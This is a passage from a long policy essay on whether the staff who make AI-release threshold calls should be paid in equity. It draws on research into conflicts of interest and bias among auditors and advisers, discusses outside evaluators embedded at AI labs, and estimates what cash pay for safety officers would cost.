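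### Does the Foundation's stake count?

The Foundation that Kolter and Christiano help to govern owns 26% of OpenAI. At the $852 billion valuation in the latest tender offer, that stake is worth about $220 billion, so a threshold call that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $11 billion. For comparison, the Foundation promised at the restructuring to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

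None of this money belongs to the committee members, so they can be disinterested under a definition based on personal wealth, however much the Foundation owns. But the federal statute would disqualify an official in their position, because it treats an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors.

The government takes such ties seriously, as Christiano's other job shows. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests frontier models. When he joined the Foundation's board, he agreed to step back from all OpenAI matters at the agency and from all of its model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. Strict conflict rules have a drawback here, because the agency lost one of the country's best-qualified evaluators for that work.

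There are two reasons to worry less about an institution's stake than a personal one. No committee member's standard of living would fall if the Foundation lost $11 billion. And the Foundation's purpose is to ensure that AI benefits humanity, so unlike a founder thinking only of their shares, it has a reason to count the harm from a disaster as well as its own financial loss.

Still, the loss would fall on things the directors care about. A board that has planned $25 billion of grants will know which hospitals or research programmes would lose funding, whereas the risk from the next model is vague and may never occur. An employee who has pledged their stock to charity faces the same temptation, but with smaller sums. The Foundation could weaken this temptation by selling shares and investing the money in a broad fund, but it would then own less of the company it is meant to control. Anthropic's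 trust avoids the problem because its Class T share controls the board and is worth nothing.

### Advising xAI for a dollar

When xAI launched in 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, became its safety adviser for a symbolic salary of one dollar and accepted no equity. His living came from his own organisation, so xAI couldn't threaten it by ending the arrangement.

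Hendrycks went further in July 2024, when he announced that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan, a company he had helped to found. His centre's political arm was sponsoring a California bill that would have required safety measures from AI developers, and critics said he stood to profit if the bill created demand for testing. People who warn about AI can have financial interests too, and giving up a stake can settle the question much faster than arguing about one's motives.

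Hendrycks's position at xAI shows the limits of financial disinterest. When the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results and did not release a report on the model until August. The public had good reason to believe that Hendrycks wasn't saying this for money, but it could not check whether the tests were any good or whether xAI would have acted on advice to wait.

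The arrangement also requires people with other income. It suits the head of a well-funded non-profit, who can advise a company for a few hours a week. But running evaluations is full-time work, and few people qualified to do it could accept a dollar a year unless another organisation also paid them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has become such an organisation. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ somewhat:

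| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Each group publishes independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less than METR does and have weaker rights to publish. Any of these evaluators, including METR, can embarrass the company but can't stop a release. The right to publish still matters a good deal, because executives who know METR will report a problem have a reason to fix it first.

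Redactions and delays can make an evaluator's report much less useful. A company has legitimate secrets, and a report on how a model could help someone build a biological weapon shouldn't include the instructions. But the passage that shows why a safety case fails may also contain the secret. If it is redacted, readers can see that the evaluator disagreed with the company but can't judge who was right. A month's delay is harmless for a study of long-term trends, but it makes a warning about next week's release mostly useless.

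METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than most evaluators. It is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Working at both companies probably also helps, since METR can keep operating after a dispute with either one.

Goodfire, a venture-backed company that builds tools for understanding what happens inside AI models, is a more awkward case because Anthropic joined a $50 million investment in it in April 2025. One of OpenAI's assessors therefore has OpenAI's main rival as a shareholder. I would not expect this to decide what Goodfire publishes, since Anthropic's investment was small and Goodfire has a reputation to protect, but a finding that held back an OpenAI model could benefit one of Goodfire's owners.

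The non-profits have a subtler version of the same problem. Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars of stock to charity, and many of them care about AI safety, so groups that evaluate models are natural recipients. If an evaluator came to rely on those gifts, its budget would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule for outside reviewers should cover expected donations of its stock.

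Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and must by law answer their questions, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The comparison also suggests that the source of an evaluator's money matters less than who controls it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its budget from fees those banks pay. The fees do little harm to its independence because a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings still has to pay them.

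### What outsiders get to see

An outsider with no stake can still inherit the bias of people who have one. Take the earlier example of 20 dangerous models, of which an officer with equity flags 12 and an officer paid in cash flags 18. Suppose an outsider judges the evidence as well as the officer paid in cash, and works alongside the officer with equity. How much the outsider adds depends on what the company shows them:

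| What the outsider sees | Dangerous models flagged by either of them |
| --- | --- |
| Only the cases that the officer with equity found worrying | 12 |
| The full evidence on half the models, chosen at random | 15 |
| The full evidence on every model | 18 |

In the first case the outsider adds nothing, because they never see the eight models that the officer wrongly passed, six of which they would have caught. The numbers are invented, and an outsider with full access would also raise more false alarms. But a trustee or committee member who reads a summary written by employees is closer to the first row than the last, so their lack of equity does little good. The METR staff at Anthropic may be close to the last row, if their access is as broad as the company suggests, but they have no vote.

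So outsiders who can see more inside a company generally have less power to stop a release. Companies could narrow the gap between access and power without changing anyone's pay. OpenAI's committee could choose the embedded assessors and set the scope of their work, so that executives couldn't limit scrutiny of their own decisions. Anthropic already lets its trustees approve reviewers, and could also require the trustees' consent before it releases any model those reviewers consider unsafe. The founders and employees could still overrule the trust, but they would have to do so openly, against a written finding by people who had nothing to gain from it.

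## Whether owning a stake changes judgment

The argument for paying safety officers in cash assumes that owning equity makes a person a worse judge of a model's dangers. Researchers studying auditors, students, corporate lawyers and accountants have found fairly consistently that people favour whichever side they work for, even when trying to be accurate. There is less evidence that a financial stake increases this bias, and most of it comes from company accounts rather than experiments.

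### Valuing a company for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

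That gap is about a third of a standard deviation and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). But no money depended on the answers, and these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after the Enron scandal, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The researchers then ran an experiment with real money and 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller, each with their own adviser, and everyone got the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients a valuation. Later each adviser gave the experimenters an estimate that no client would see, and earned an extra $3 if it fell within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

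On average, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Distorting a private estimate gained them nothing and could lose them $3, so they evidently believed their own numbers. They knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

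The researchers varied how they paid the advisers, which bears on the question of equity. Some received a flat $9. A second group received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million that the final price moved in their client's favor, and a third received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The form of pay did not significantly affect the private estimates, and advisers on the flat fee were biased too.

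This counts against Adam Scholl's proposal, since it suggests that a safety officer on a flat salary would still lean towards the company. It is much weaker evidence that equity is harmless. With 56 advisers split between two sides and three kinds of pay, each group had only about nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny. An adviser who moved the price by $5 million earned $2.50, whereas an employee with the mean Anthropic holding would lose $2.2 million if a threshold decision took 5% off the share price.

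The researchers offer another possible explanation: money is such an obvious motive that people don't need to believe what they say for it. An adviser who argued for a high price to earn a commission can think "I said that for the money" and then estimate the value afresh. An adviser on a flat fee can't explain the arguments that way, and may conclude that they were good. If that is right, a safety officer might find it easier to guard against the influence of their shares than against loyalty to colleagues.

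In a further experiment, all the advisers received a flat $9, and the researchers varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. Sellers' advisers again gave much higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The estimates of advisers who never met their clients favoured those clients by $1.4 million on average, and the other advisers' estimates did so by $3.5 million, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). As a group, the advisers were also too confident. When the researchers let them bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

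A company may be able to use this bias well, because a safety officer's side need not be the side that wants to release. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, describes research on psychologists who assess how dangerous a criminal defendant is. Given the same facts, those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defense had. An officer whose job was to make the case against release might likewise lean towards finding danger, and someone else could weigh that case against the case for release. However, the auditors in the first experiment had no instructions to argue for anybody, and knowing who had hired them was enough to bias them.

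### Predicting a judge's award

Another group of experiments used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Two participants, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each predicted what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned a reward for coming close. They then tried to settle, and each paid $5,000 in notional legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. In early versions of the experiment, plaintiffs' predictions were nearly twice as high as defendants'.

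Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, looked for a cure, using 49 pairs of business students. They asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award:

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. In earlier work by the same researchers, disputants who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. A briefing on conflicts of interest would therefore probably do little to reduce a safety officer's bias. Requiring the officer to write down the best argument against their own conclusion before signing it might do more, and would take very little effort.

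*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traced self-serving bias to selective evaluation of the evidence, and documented it outside the laboratory in pay talks between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. In a simulated negotiation reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), the more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer their strikes lasted. The strikes cost both sides money, so people who were only pretending to believe in their case would have had good reason to stop.

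These effects may be smaller than the early experiments suggest. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment in which some people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence and others learned afterwards. Those who knew their side first settled less often, as in the original, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data suggested there was probably no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success because the difference was in the same direction.

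Other findings on self-serving beliefs have replicated less well. In one well-known game, people who could take more money from a partner seemed to convince themselves that the partner was cheating. A replication large enough to detect the original effect did not find it.

The replicated part of the lawsuit experiment matters because a safety officer with equity can't read the evidence before learning about the stake. They already know roughly what their shares are worth when a test begins, and if the order affects judgment even a little, knowing the stake first is worse.

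### Why ambiguity should widen the bias

People who want a particular answer usually can't just believe it. They need a reading of the evidence that they could defend, and vague evidence offers more of those. Suppose that the fairest reading of some evidence is a number E, that defensible readings run from E − r to E + r, and that a person drifts a fraction m of the way from the fairest reading towards the one they would like. Then

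**bias = m × r**

The same wish for a particular answer can shift an officer's judgment further when the evidence is more ambiguous. Anthropic has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose the fairest estimate is that AI has multiplied the pace by 2.2, but an officer who wants the threshold not to be crossed moves halfway from that estimate to the lowest defensible one. If defensible estimates run from 2.1 to 2.3, the officer will say 2.15 and declare the threshold crossed. If they run from 1.4 to 3.0, the same officer, with an equally strong wish, will say 1.8 and declare it not crossed.

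This is a simplification, but it fits the research that Moore and co-authors reviewed in an earlier article on auditors. Even a superficial tie to one side leads both professionals and laypeople to read ambiguous information in that side's favor. For the 2010 experiment with auditors, the researchers deliberately chose cases that the rules didn't settle, so the results may not extend to questions with clear answers, where auditors might well show no bias.

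A company can therefore reduce the bias by changing what its officers stand to gain or by writing thresholds that leave less to interpret. Anthropic has tried to write such thresholds and found it hard.

Bias can also enter through what people choose to check. They tend to accept welcome evidence and look for flaws in the unwelcome kind. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, and that repeat runs make independent errors:

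| What the officer does | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the test once | 80% | 20% |
| Repeats only alarming results, and flags a model if both runs alarm | 64% | 4% |
| Repeats only reassuring results, and flags a model if either run alarms | 96% | 36% |

Repeating a test after a surprising result is good practice, so an officer who repeated tests only after alarming results could honestly claim to have double-checked. The company could prevent this selective repetition by deciding before the first run which results will require a repeat.

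### Moral seduction

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures on professionals to slant their conclusions. On this account, most professionals who end up serving the wrong interest never decide to do so, notice none of the individual steps, and go on thinking that outsiders exaggerate the problem.

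The article illustrates this with an auditor and a client over four years:

1. The auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow.
2. The client goes slightly past the edge. Objecting now would suggest that the first decision was wrong, so the auditor looks away.
3. The auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit.
4. Both of them are now covering up what they did before.

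The same thing could happen at an AI company without anyone breaking a rule. The company might release a model based on a debatable interpretation of its test results. The next model is slightly more capable and the evidence is slightly worse, but holding it back would raise the question of why the company released the last one.

Going along is harder to stop because someone who objects disappoints their colleagues and loses money immediately, while someone who goes along only risks disgrace later. People who must choose between a certain loss and a chance of a larger one tend to take the chance. Moore and colleagues make this point in response to the common argument that accounting firms have reputations to protect. An individual auditor's career may depend on keeping one client happy, even though the firm has a reputation to protect.

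Auditors saw no problem. In 2000, Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of their professional body, told the SEC, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He was probably sincere, but the theory predicts that auditors would say this whether or not it was true.

Many experiments support the biases behind moral seduction, but the four-year story is explicitly a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. One part of the theory also did badly in a later test. According to the 2006 article, people more readily approve someone else's slanted proposal than make one themselves, which would matter for executives who sign off on a draft. In the 2010 experiment, some auditors worked out their own answer before judging the company's and others judged the company's first, but the order made no difference.

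Moral seduction is also hard to recognize from outside. It would produce a series of small, reasonable changes, like Anthropic's revisions of its research threshold, but an honest company that learned its first wording was poor would make the same kind of changes.

The article's most useful advice is about whom people answer to. People who must justify themselves to someone whose views they know tend to drift towards those views, and then to find reasons for what they have already done. They think more self-critically when they answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. A safety officer who reports to a chief executive eager to launch is therefore likely to drift towards favouring the launch. Having to defend the analysis to an outside specialist first would probably make the officer more self-critical.

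Arthur Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. Senior people at the firm overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

### Disclosing the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can discount the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in an experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation. Some of the 147 student participants estimated how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw for ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, gave them advice.

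The students making the estimates always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20.16 | $3.32 |
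| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Cain suggests two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners trusted the advice less after disclosure, but not by enough. Disclosure raised the advised figure by $4, but listeners discounted it by less than $2.50 more than they did without disclosure. Their estimates were less accurate and they earned less money. A later replication using house prices also found that disclosure made advice more biased. It found little sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice, but the combined results of the two studies showed that disclosure left them worse off.

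People are bad at ignoring a number once they have heard it. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate facts such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. Trustees who read a risk estimate by an employee with stock may also have trouble ignoring it, even if the employee discloses the stock on the first page.

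Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased or less, depending on what advisers think their profession expects. Where the norm is to put clients first, disclosure reminds advisers of it. Most safety staff think their job is to protect the public, so disclosure might make them more careful.

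Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the more encouraging experiments on disclosure apply to real professions. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In ordinary life the adviser usually means well, and listeners don't know how much to discount the advice, and some don't discount it at all. Maderer (2019) reported a study in which telling a journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on how they rated the papers.

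This suggests that Holden Karnofsky's habit of disclosing his conflict at the start of meetings was honest but may not have helped his listeners much. Disclosure to someone who can act on it is more promising. A board that learns an evaluator holds $10 million of stock can give the decision to someone else instead of guessing how far to adjust the evaluator's conclusions.

The board could also forbid such holdings, but it would have to check that people complied. Bazerman and Loewenstein note in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. Few of them brought their holdings into compliance, even though the rule was unambiguous and they knew in advance that regulators would inspect their portfolios.

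Who writes the rules also matters. Research by Loewenstein and others, as described by Carnegie Mellon University, found that physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when judging conflict-of-interest rules for their own fields. The idea came from doctors' objections to a hospital's new policy, which made the researchers wonder whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if they were about a different profession. Anthropic's policy is stricter about outside reviewers' stock than about its own officer's, which is at least the pattern we would expect from this research.

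### Accountants, lawyers and bank risk officers

Field studies involve real salaries and real decisions, but companies choose how to pay people, so a company that pays its accountants bonuses may differ in other ways from one that doesn't.

Ordinary company accountants are a good comparison for the staff who test AI models, since both produce numbers that someone more senior will sign. *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024) used a private database of individual accountants' pay contracts. According to the researchers' earlier summary, *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (2022), companies that paid their accountants relatively well tended to publish better financial reports, but the reports tended to be worse where more of that pay was contingent rather than fixed. Both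 patterns were stronger at companies whose top executives had more to gain from misreporting.

This is probably the best evidence for Scholl's proposal, because it separates the amount of pay from its form. It supports paying safety staff full value in cash and counts against asking them to take less pay. But contingent pay includes bonuses as well as equity, so the result isn't specific to shares.

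*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) found that companies that gave ordinary staff more equity did more earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better. The researchers caution that stock options also encourage harder work, which may more than make up for this. That is a fair defense of paying engineers in stock, but a weaker defense of paying evaluators that way, because their main output is a judgment that others need to trust. The researchers also advise those who monitor a company's accounts to look more closely when its staff hold a lot of equity.

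Equity may also keep people quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their results. The researchers interpreted this as an effort to discourage whistleblowing.

A company's general counsel, its top lawyer, resembles a senior safety officer in being responsible for stopping colleagues from breaking the law. In *Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam compared companies where this lawyer was among the five best-paid executives with companies where they weren't. Companies with highly paid lawyers had more aggressive accounting, for example in how much they set aside for lawsuits. But the same lawyers played an important part in keeping their companies within accounting rules. They seem to have tolerated moderately aggressive accounting, but not anything that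 might have lost them their position.

A safety officer who behaved like these lawyers would block a flagrant breach of the company's framework and accept a generous reading of a vague threshold. That would help prevent some failures, but frameworks for the most dangerous capabilities have many vague thresholds. The study can't show that equity caused the lawyers' behavior, because it measured how much they earned rather than how much of it was stock, and being among the top five also reflects rank.

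Smith School of Business' *Are internal watchdogs more like bloodhounds or poodles* summarizes research that covered more than 3,000 companies and found that having a gatekeeper among the top executives significantly reduced accounting fraud, profitable insider trading and the backdating of stock options. Executives of listed companies nearly always receive some stock, so a financial stake evidently doesn't make a gatekeeper useless.

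Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found something similar for banks. They scored US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. They treated high pay as a sign that a bank takes its risk officer seriously. A safety officer with a small salary and no equity might be free of one bias but easier to ignore.

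### How far this carries over to threshold calls

Bias is probably worse in threshold calls than in most of these cases. Threshold calls are rare, so an officer gets little chance to learn from mistakes, and even practice may not help much. In the coin experiment, estimates didn't improve over three rounds in which everyone learned the true values, though three rounds is very few. When an officer clears a model and nothing goes wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the model was safe or the company was lucky.

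Groups usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which reduces random errors but not a bias that the members share. Suppose ten evaluators estimate how much AI has sped up research. Each makes a random error of about 0.6 and also tends to estimate 0.4 too low, because they all want to release the model. Averaging their estimates cuts the random error to about 0.2, but the average is still 0.4 too low. It would be less biased if some evaluators wanted a different answer or had no reason to prefer any answer.

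The harm from a safety failure also falls mainly on people outside the company, and a safety officer never hears from these potential victims but hears from colleagues every day. Armour, Gordon and Min worry that paying company directors in stock draws their attention to matters likely to raise the share price soon, even though compliance failures often harm outsiders, as BP's oil spills did. They fear that boards paid this way may uncritically support managers they should be restraining.

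Other differences suggest that equity would sway a safety officer less than the assigned role swayed the students. The students who played plaintiffs had no views about the lawsuit until the experimenters gave them a side. Many safety officers chose their career because they were afraid of AI, and they would die in the worst outcomes. Equity may not outweigh those motives.

Equity would be a badly calibrated way to offset the judgment of people who are too easily alarmed, though someone could argue for it on those grounds. Its influence depends on when a person joined and how the share price has moved since, which have little to do with how easily that person is alarmed. It would therefore have almost no effect on an anxious new hire but a very large one on a level-headed early employee.

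None of these studies involved the staff of AI companies. Comparing the risk estimates of staff with and without equity wouldn't isolate the effect of owning it, because people who turn down stock are probably more worried about AI to begin with. Comparing early employees, who own far more stock, with recent ones wouldn't isolate it either, because early employees also joined when AI was less capable and have spent longer among colleagues who build it.

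The experiments do help in interpreting what staff say about themselves. Drake Thomas says his Anthropic equity barely affects him, which is some evidence that it doesn't affect him much, particularly as he volunteered other influences he thought much stronger. He may be right that they are stronger, since the advisers in the valuation experiment leaned towards their clients whether or not they were on commission. But those advisers knew they were biased, tried to correct for it with money at stake, and still greatly underestimated how far off they were.

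## What recruiting safety staff without equity would cost

If equity even slightly worsens a safety officer's judgment, a company has to weigh that harm against the cost of paying the officer another way. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion in all, according to figures Fore reported. Paying 30 safety officers the same average in cash instead of equity would cost $45 million a year, or 0.75% of that total.

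Even that overstates the burden, because the company would also stop giving these 30 people $45 million of stock. If it were short of cash, it could sell those shares to investors and pay them with the proceeds. At $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 540,000 shares a year. It sold about 980 million in its listing, which raised $81.3 billion according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

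Both inputs are uncertain. Thirty is a guess, and senior researchers may receive more than the average. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists at a late-stage startup can get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. Such grants usually vest over several years, so $4 million a year is a high estimate:

| Safety officers | Equity replaced per person | Cost per year | Share of $6 billion |
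| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $1.5 million | $45 million | 0.75% |
| 30 | $4 million | $120 million | 2% |
| 300 | $1.5 million | $450 million | 7.5% |
| 300 | $4 million | $1.2 billion | 20% |

The cost is small as long as the group is small.

### Growth in the share price

These sums leave out growth in the equity's value. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), and about $1.5 trillion at its offering price six months later. Before dilution from new shares, a $1.5 million grant made in May would have grown to about $2.33 million, or 1.55 times its original value. An officer who took $1.5 million in cash instead would have missed a gain of about $830,000. If the $1.5 trillion includes the money raised in the listing, each share rose to at most about 1.47 times its May value.

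People who joined a little earlier without equity would have missed a far larger gain. Garfinkle notes that Anthropic's valuation was still $183 billion in December 2025, about an eighth of its value at the listing.

The company can't make up the difference afterwards without restoring the conflict of interest. Suppose it promised to pay the officer whatever the May grant would have been worth. The officer would own no shares but would still lose about $117,000 if a threshold call took 5% off the offering price. Even without a formal promise, giving cash-paid officers a bonus whenever the stock has done well has the same effect, because they will come to expect it.

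The company could instead pay a fixed premium, agreed in advance, so that the officers' pay wouldn't depend on whether the share price rose. Suppose a grant vests in four equal yearly parts and a candidate expects the share price to rise 20% a year. The candidate would expect the parts to be worth 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07 times their original value, or 1.61 times on average. Matching that expectation for 30 officers would cost about $72 million a year instead of $45 million, still only 1.2% of $6 billion.

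It is debatable whether safety staff should get any premium for going without equity. Part of the growth investors expect from shares is compensation for the risk of losing money, and an officer paid in cash doesn't take that risk. The officer can also get some growth by putting the cash in an index fund. In principle, someone whose job already depends on the company should prefer a dollar of cash to a dollar of its stock.

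But people who join an AI company are often optimistic about its shares. Anthropic's staff sold less stock in early 2026 than investors wanted to buy, though they seem to have become more cautious since the listing. According to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), wealth advisers described employees as very confident in the company but wanting to sell their shares soon because they feared large price swings. A listed company may therefore find it easier to recruit people for cash alone than a private one whose valuation has only risen.

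Shares can also fall. Pau reported in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that Cerebras, which makes AI chips, lost much of its market value in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept their shares. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price within a week. An officer paid in cash instead of equity would have avoided that fall but also missed the earlier rise.

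### What people accept without equity

Several organisations already hire people to assess AI models without offering them equity. The closest comparison is METR, which advertises technical jobs (METR, 2026) at salaries not far from those of Anthropic's senior software engineers, as reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Governments pay much less, judging by two job adverts: *Misuse Red Team*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, from NIST for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

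| Employer | Job | Posted salary in 2026 | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| Anthropic | Staff software engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | Yes |
| CAISI | Frontier assessment | $121,785–$197,200 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | No |

University researchers generally earn even less. The closest comparisons are research jobs at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, and a job in a programme that the US standards agency NIST runs with universities. The Turing jobs pay £46,415 to £59,000, according to the institute's *Vacancies*, and NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* lists pay of $60,000 to $120,000.

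METR's staff therefore give up equity but little or no salary. An engineer with a $405,000 salary and $1.5 million of stock a year would earn about $1.9 million, nearly four times the top of METR's pay range. METR will pay exceptional researchers well above that range, though probably not enough to close the gap.

This suggests that a company could hire some good safety officers for much less than the full value of the equity. But in return for lower pay, METR's staff get to work for an organisation that no AI company owns. A safety officer at Anthropic on METR's pay would work for the same chief executive as colleagues who earned several times as much.

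Employers without equity have also had to raise their pay. The bottom of METR's pay range for research engineers has risen by more than half since 2024, when the range was $180,000 to $420,000. At the UK institute's top grade, a technical allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, advertised for a chief research officer in frontier AI at £230,000 plus a pension.

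The US government still struggles to hire. NIST filled another CAISI research post under special rules for jobs with "a severe shortage of candidates". Low pay could be one reason, and the centre's restriction to US citizens could be another. The UK institute, by contrast, has attracted former staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Job adverts show what an employer offers but not who turned the job down. A company that cut its safety officers' pay to METR's level might fill every post without knowing how many better candidates it had lost.

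### Deciding who counts

Counting 300 people as safety officers instead of 30 makes the cost ten times larger, so a company has a financial reason to define the role narrowly. At Anthropic, the narrowest definition would cover only Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. It would leave out the experts whose judgment largely determines what those two read.

The federal standard of taking part "personally and substantially" would cover the experts. A company could apply it by listing, for each report, everyone who could have changed its conclusion. That would include someone who decided a strange test result was a glitch, but not an engineer who kept the servers running. The list would probably change from report to report. Someone who contributed to one report and then went back to other work would be a borderline case.

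The company would also have to know what its safety staff owned. CAISI's researchers must file a confidential report on their finances within 30 days of starting work and every year after. A company could ask the same of its safety officers at almost no cost, even if it left their pay unchanged.

### Moving in and out of the role

Evaluators often need recent experience of building models, so a company won't want to keep them in a separate career forever. An engineer who expects stock on returning to a product team has a smaller conflict of interest if the company promises stock worth a set dollar amount, as TurnTrout wanted Google to do, instead of a set number of shares. The engineer would still have some financial interest in the company staying rich enough to keep its promise, but an ordinary delay to one model would hardly threaten that.

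Moving from a product team to the safety team is harder than the reverse, because the engineer usually already holds a lot of stock.

### Staff who already own stock

The people best qualified to judge a model have often worked at the company for years, so they tend to own the most stock. The average Anthropic employee held between $17.5 million and $44 million of stock at the offering price. If half of that was unvested, exchanging that half for cash would cost about $260 million to $660 million for 30 people. The company would get back shares of equal value, but it would need far more cash than the $45 million a year for new pay. It could spend less by choosing recent hires, but they would have less experience.

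Officers can sell their vested shares themselves, but not quickly. 虎嗅网 reported that most of Anthropic's ordinary employees must sell through preset plans and wait 60 days after setting up a plan before their first sale. US rules also require them to set up the plan while they have no important inside information, which may be impossible for someone already testing an unreleased model. The company would do better to choose its safety officers several months ahead, so they could sell before starting the job.

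The co-founders' recent sales have hardly reduced their exposure. Tangermann reported that the seven had filed to sell $1.96 billion of stock, or about $280 million each. That is 1.4% of what each holds. Their agreements let them sell up to 29% after the company reports its first-quarter earnings. If Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan did so at the offering price, each would still have about $14 billion of stock.

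### Tax on the sale

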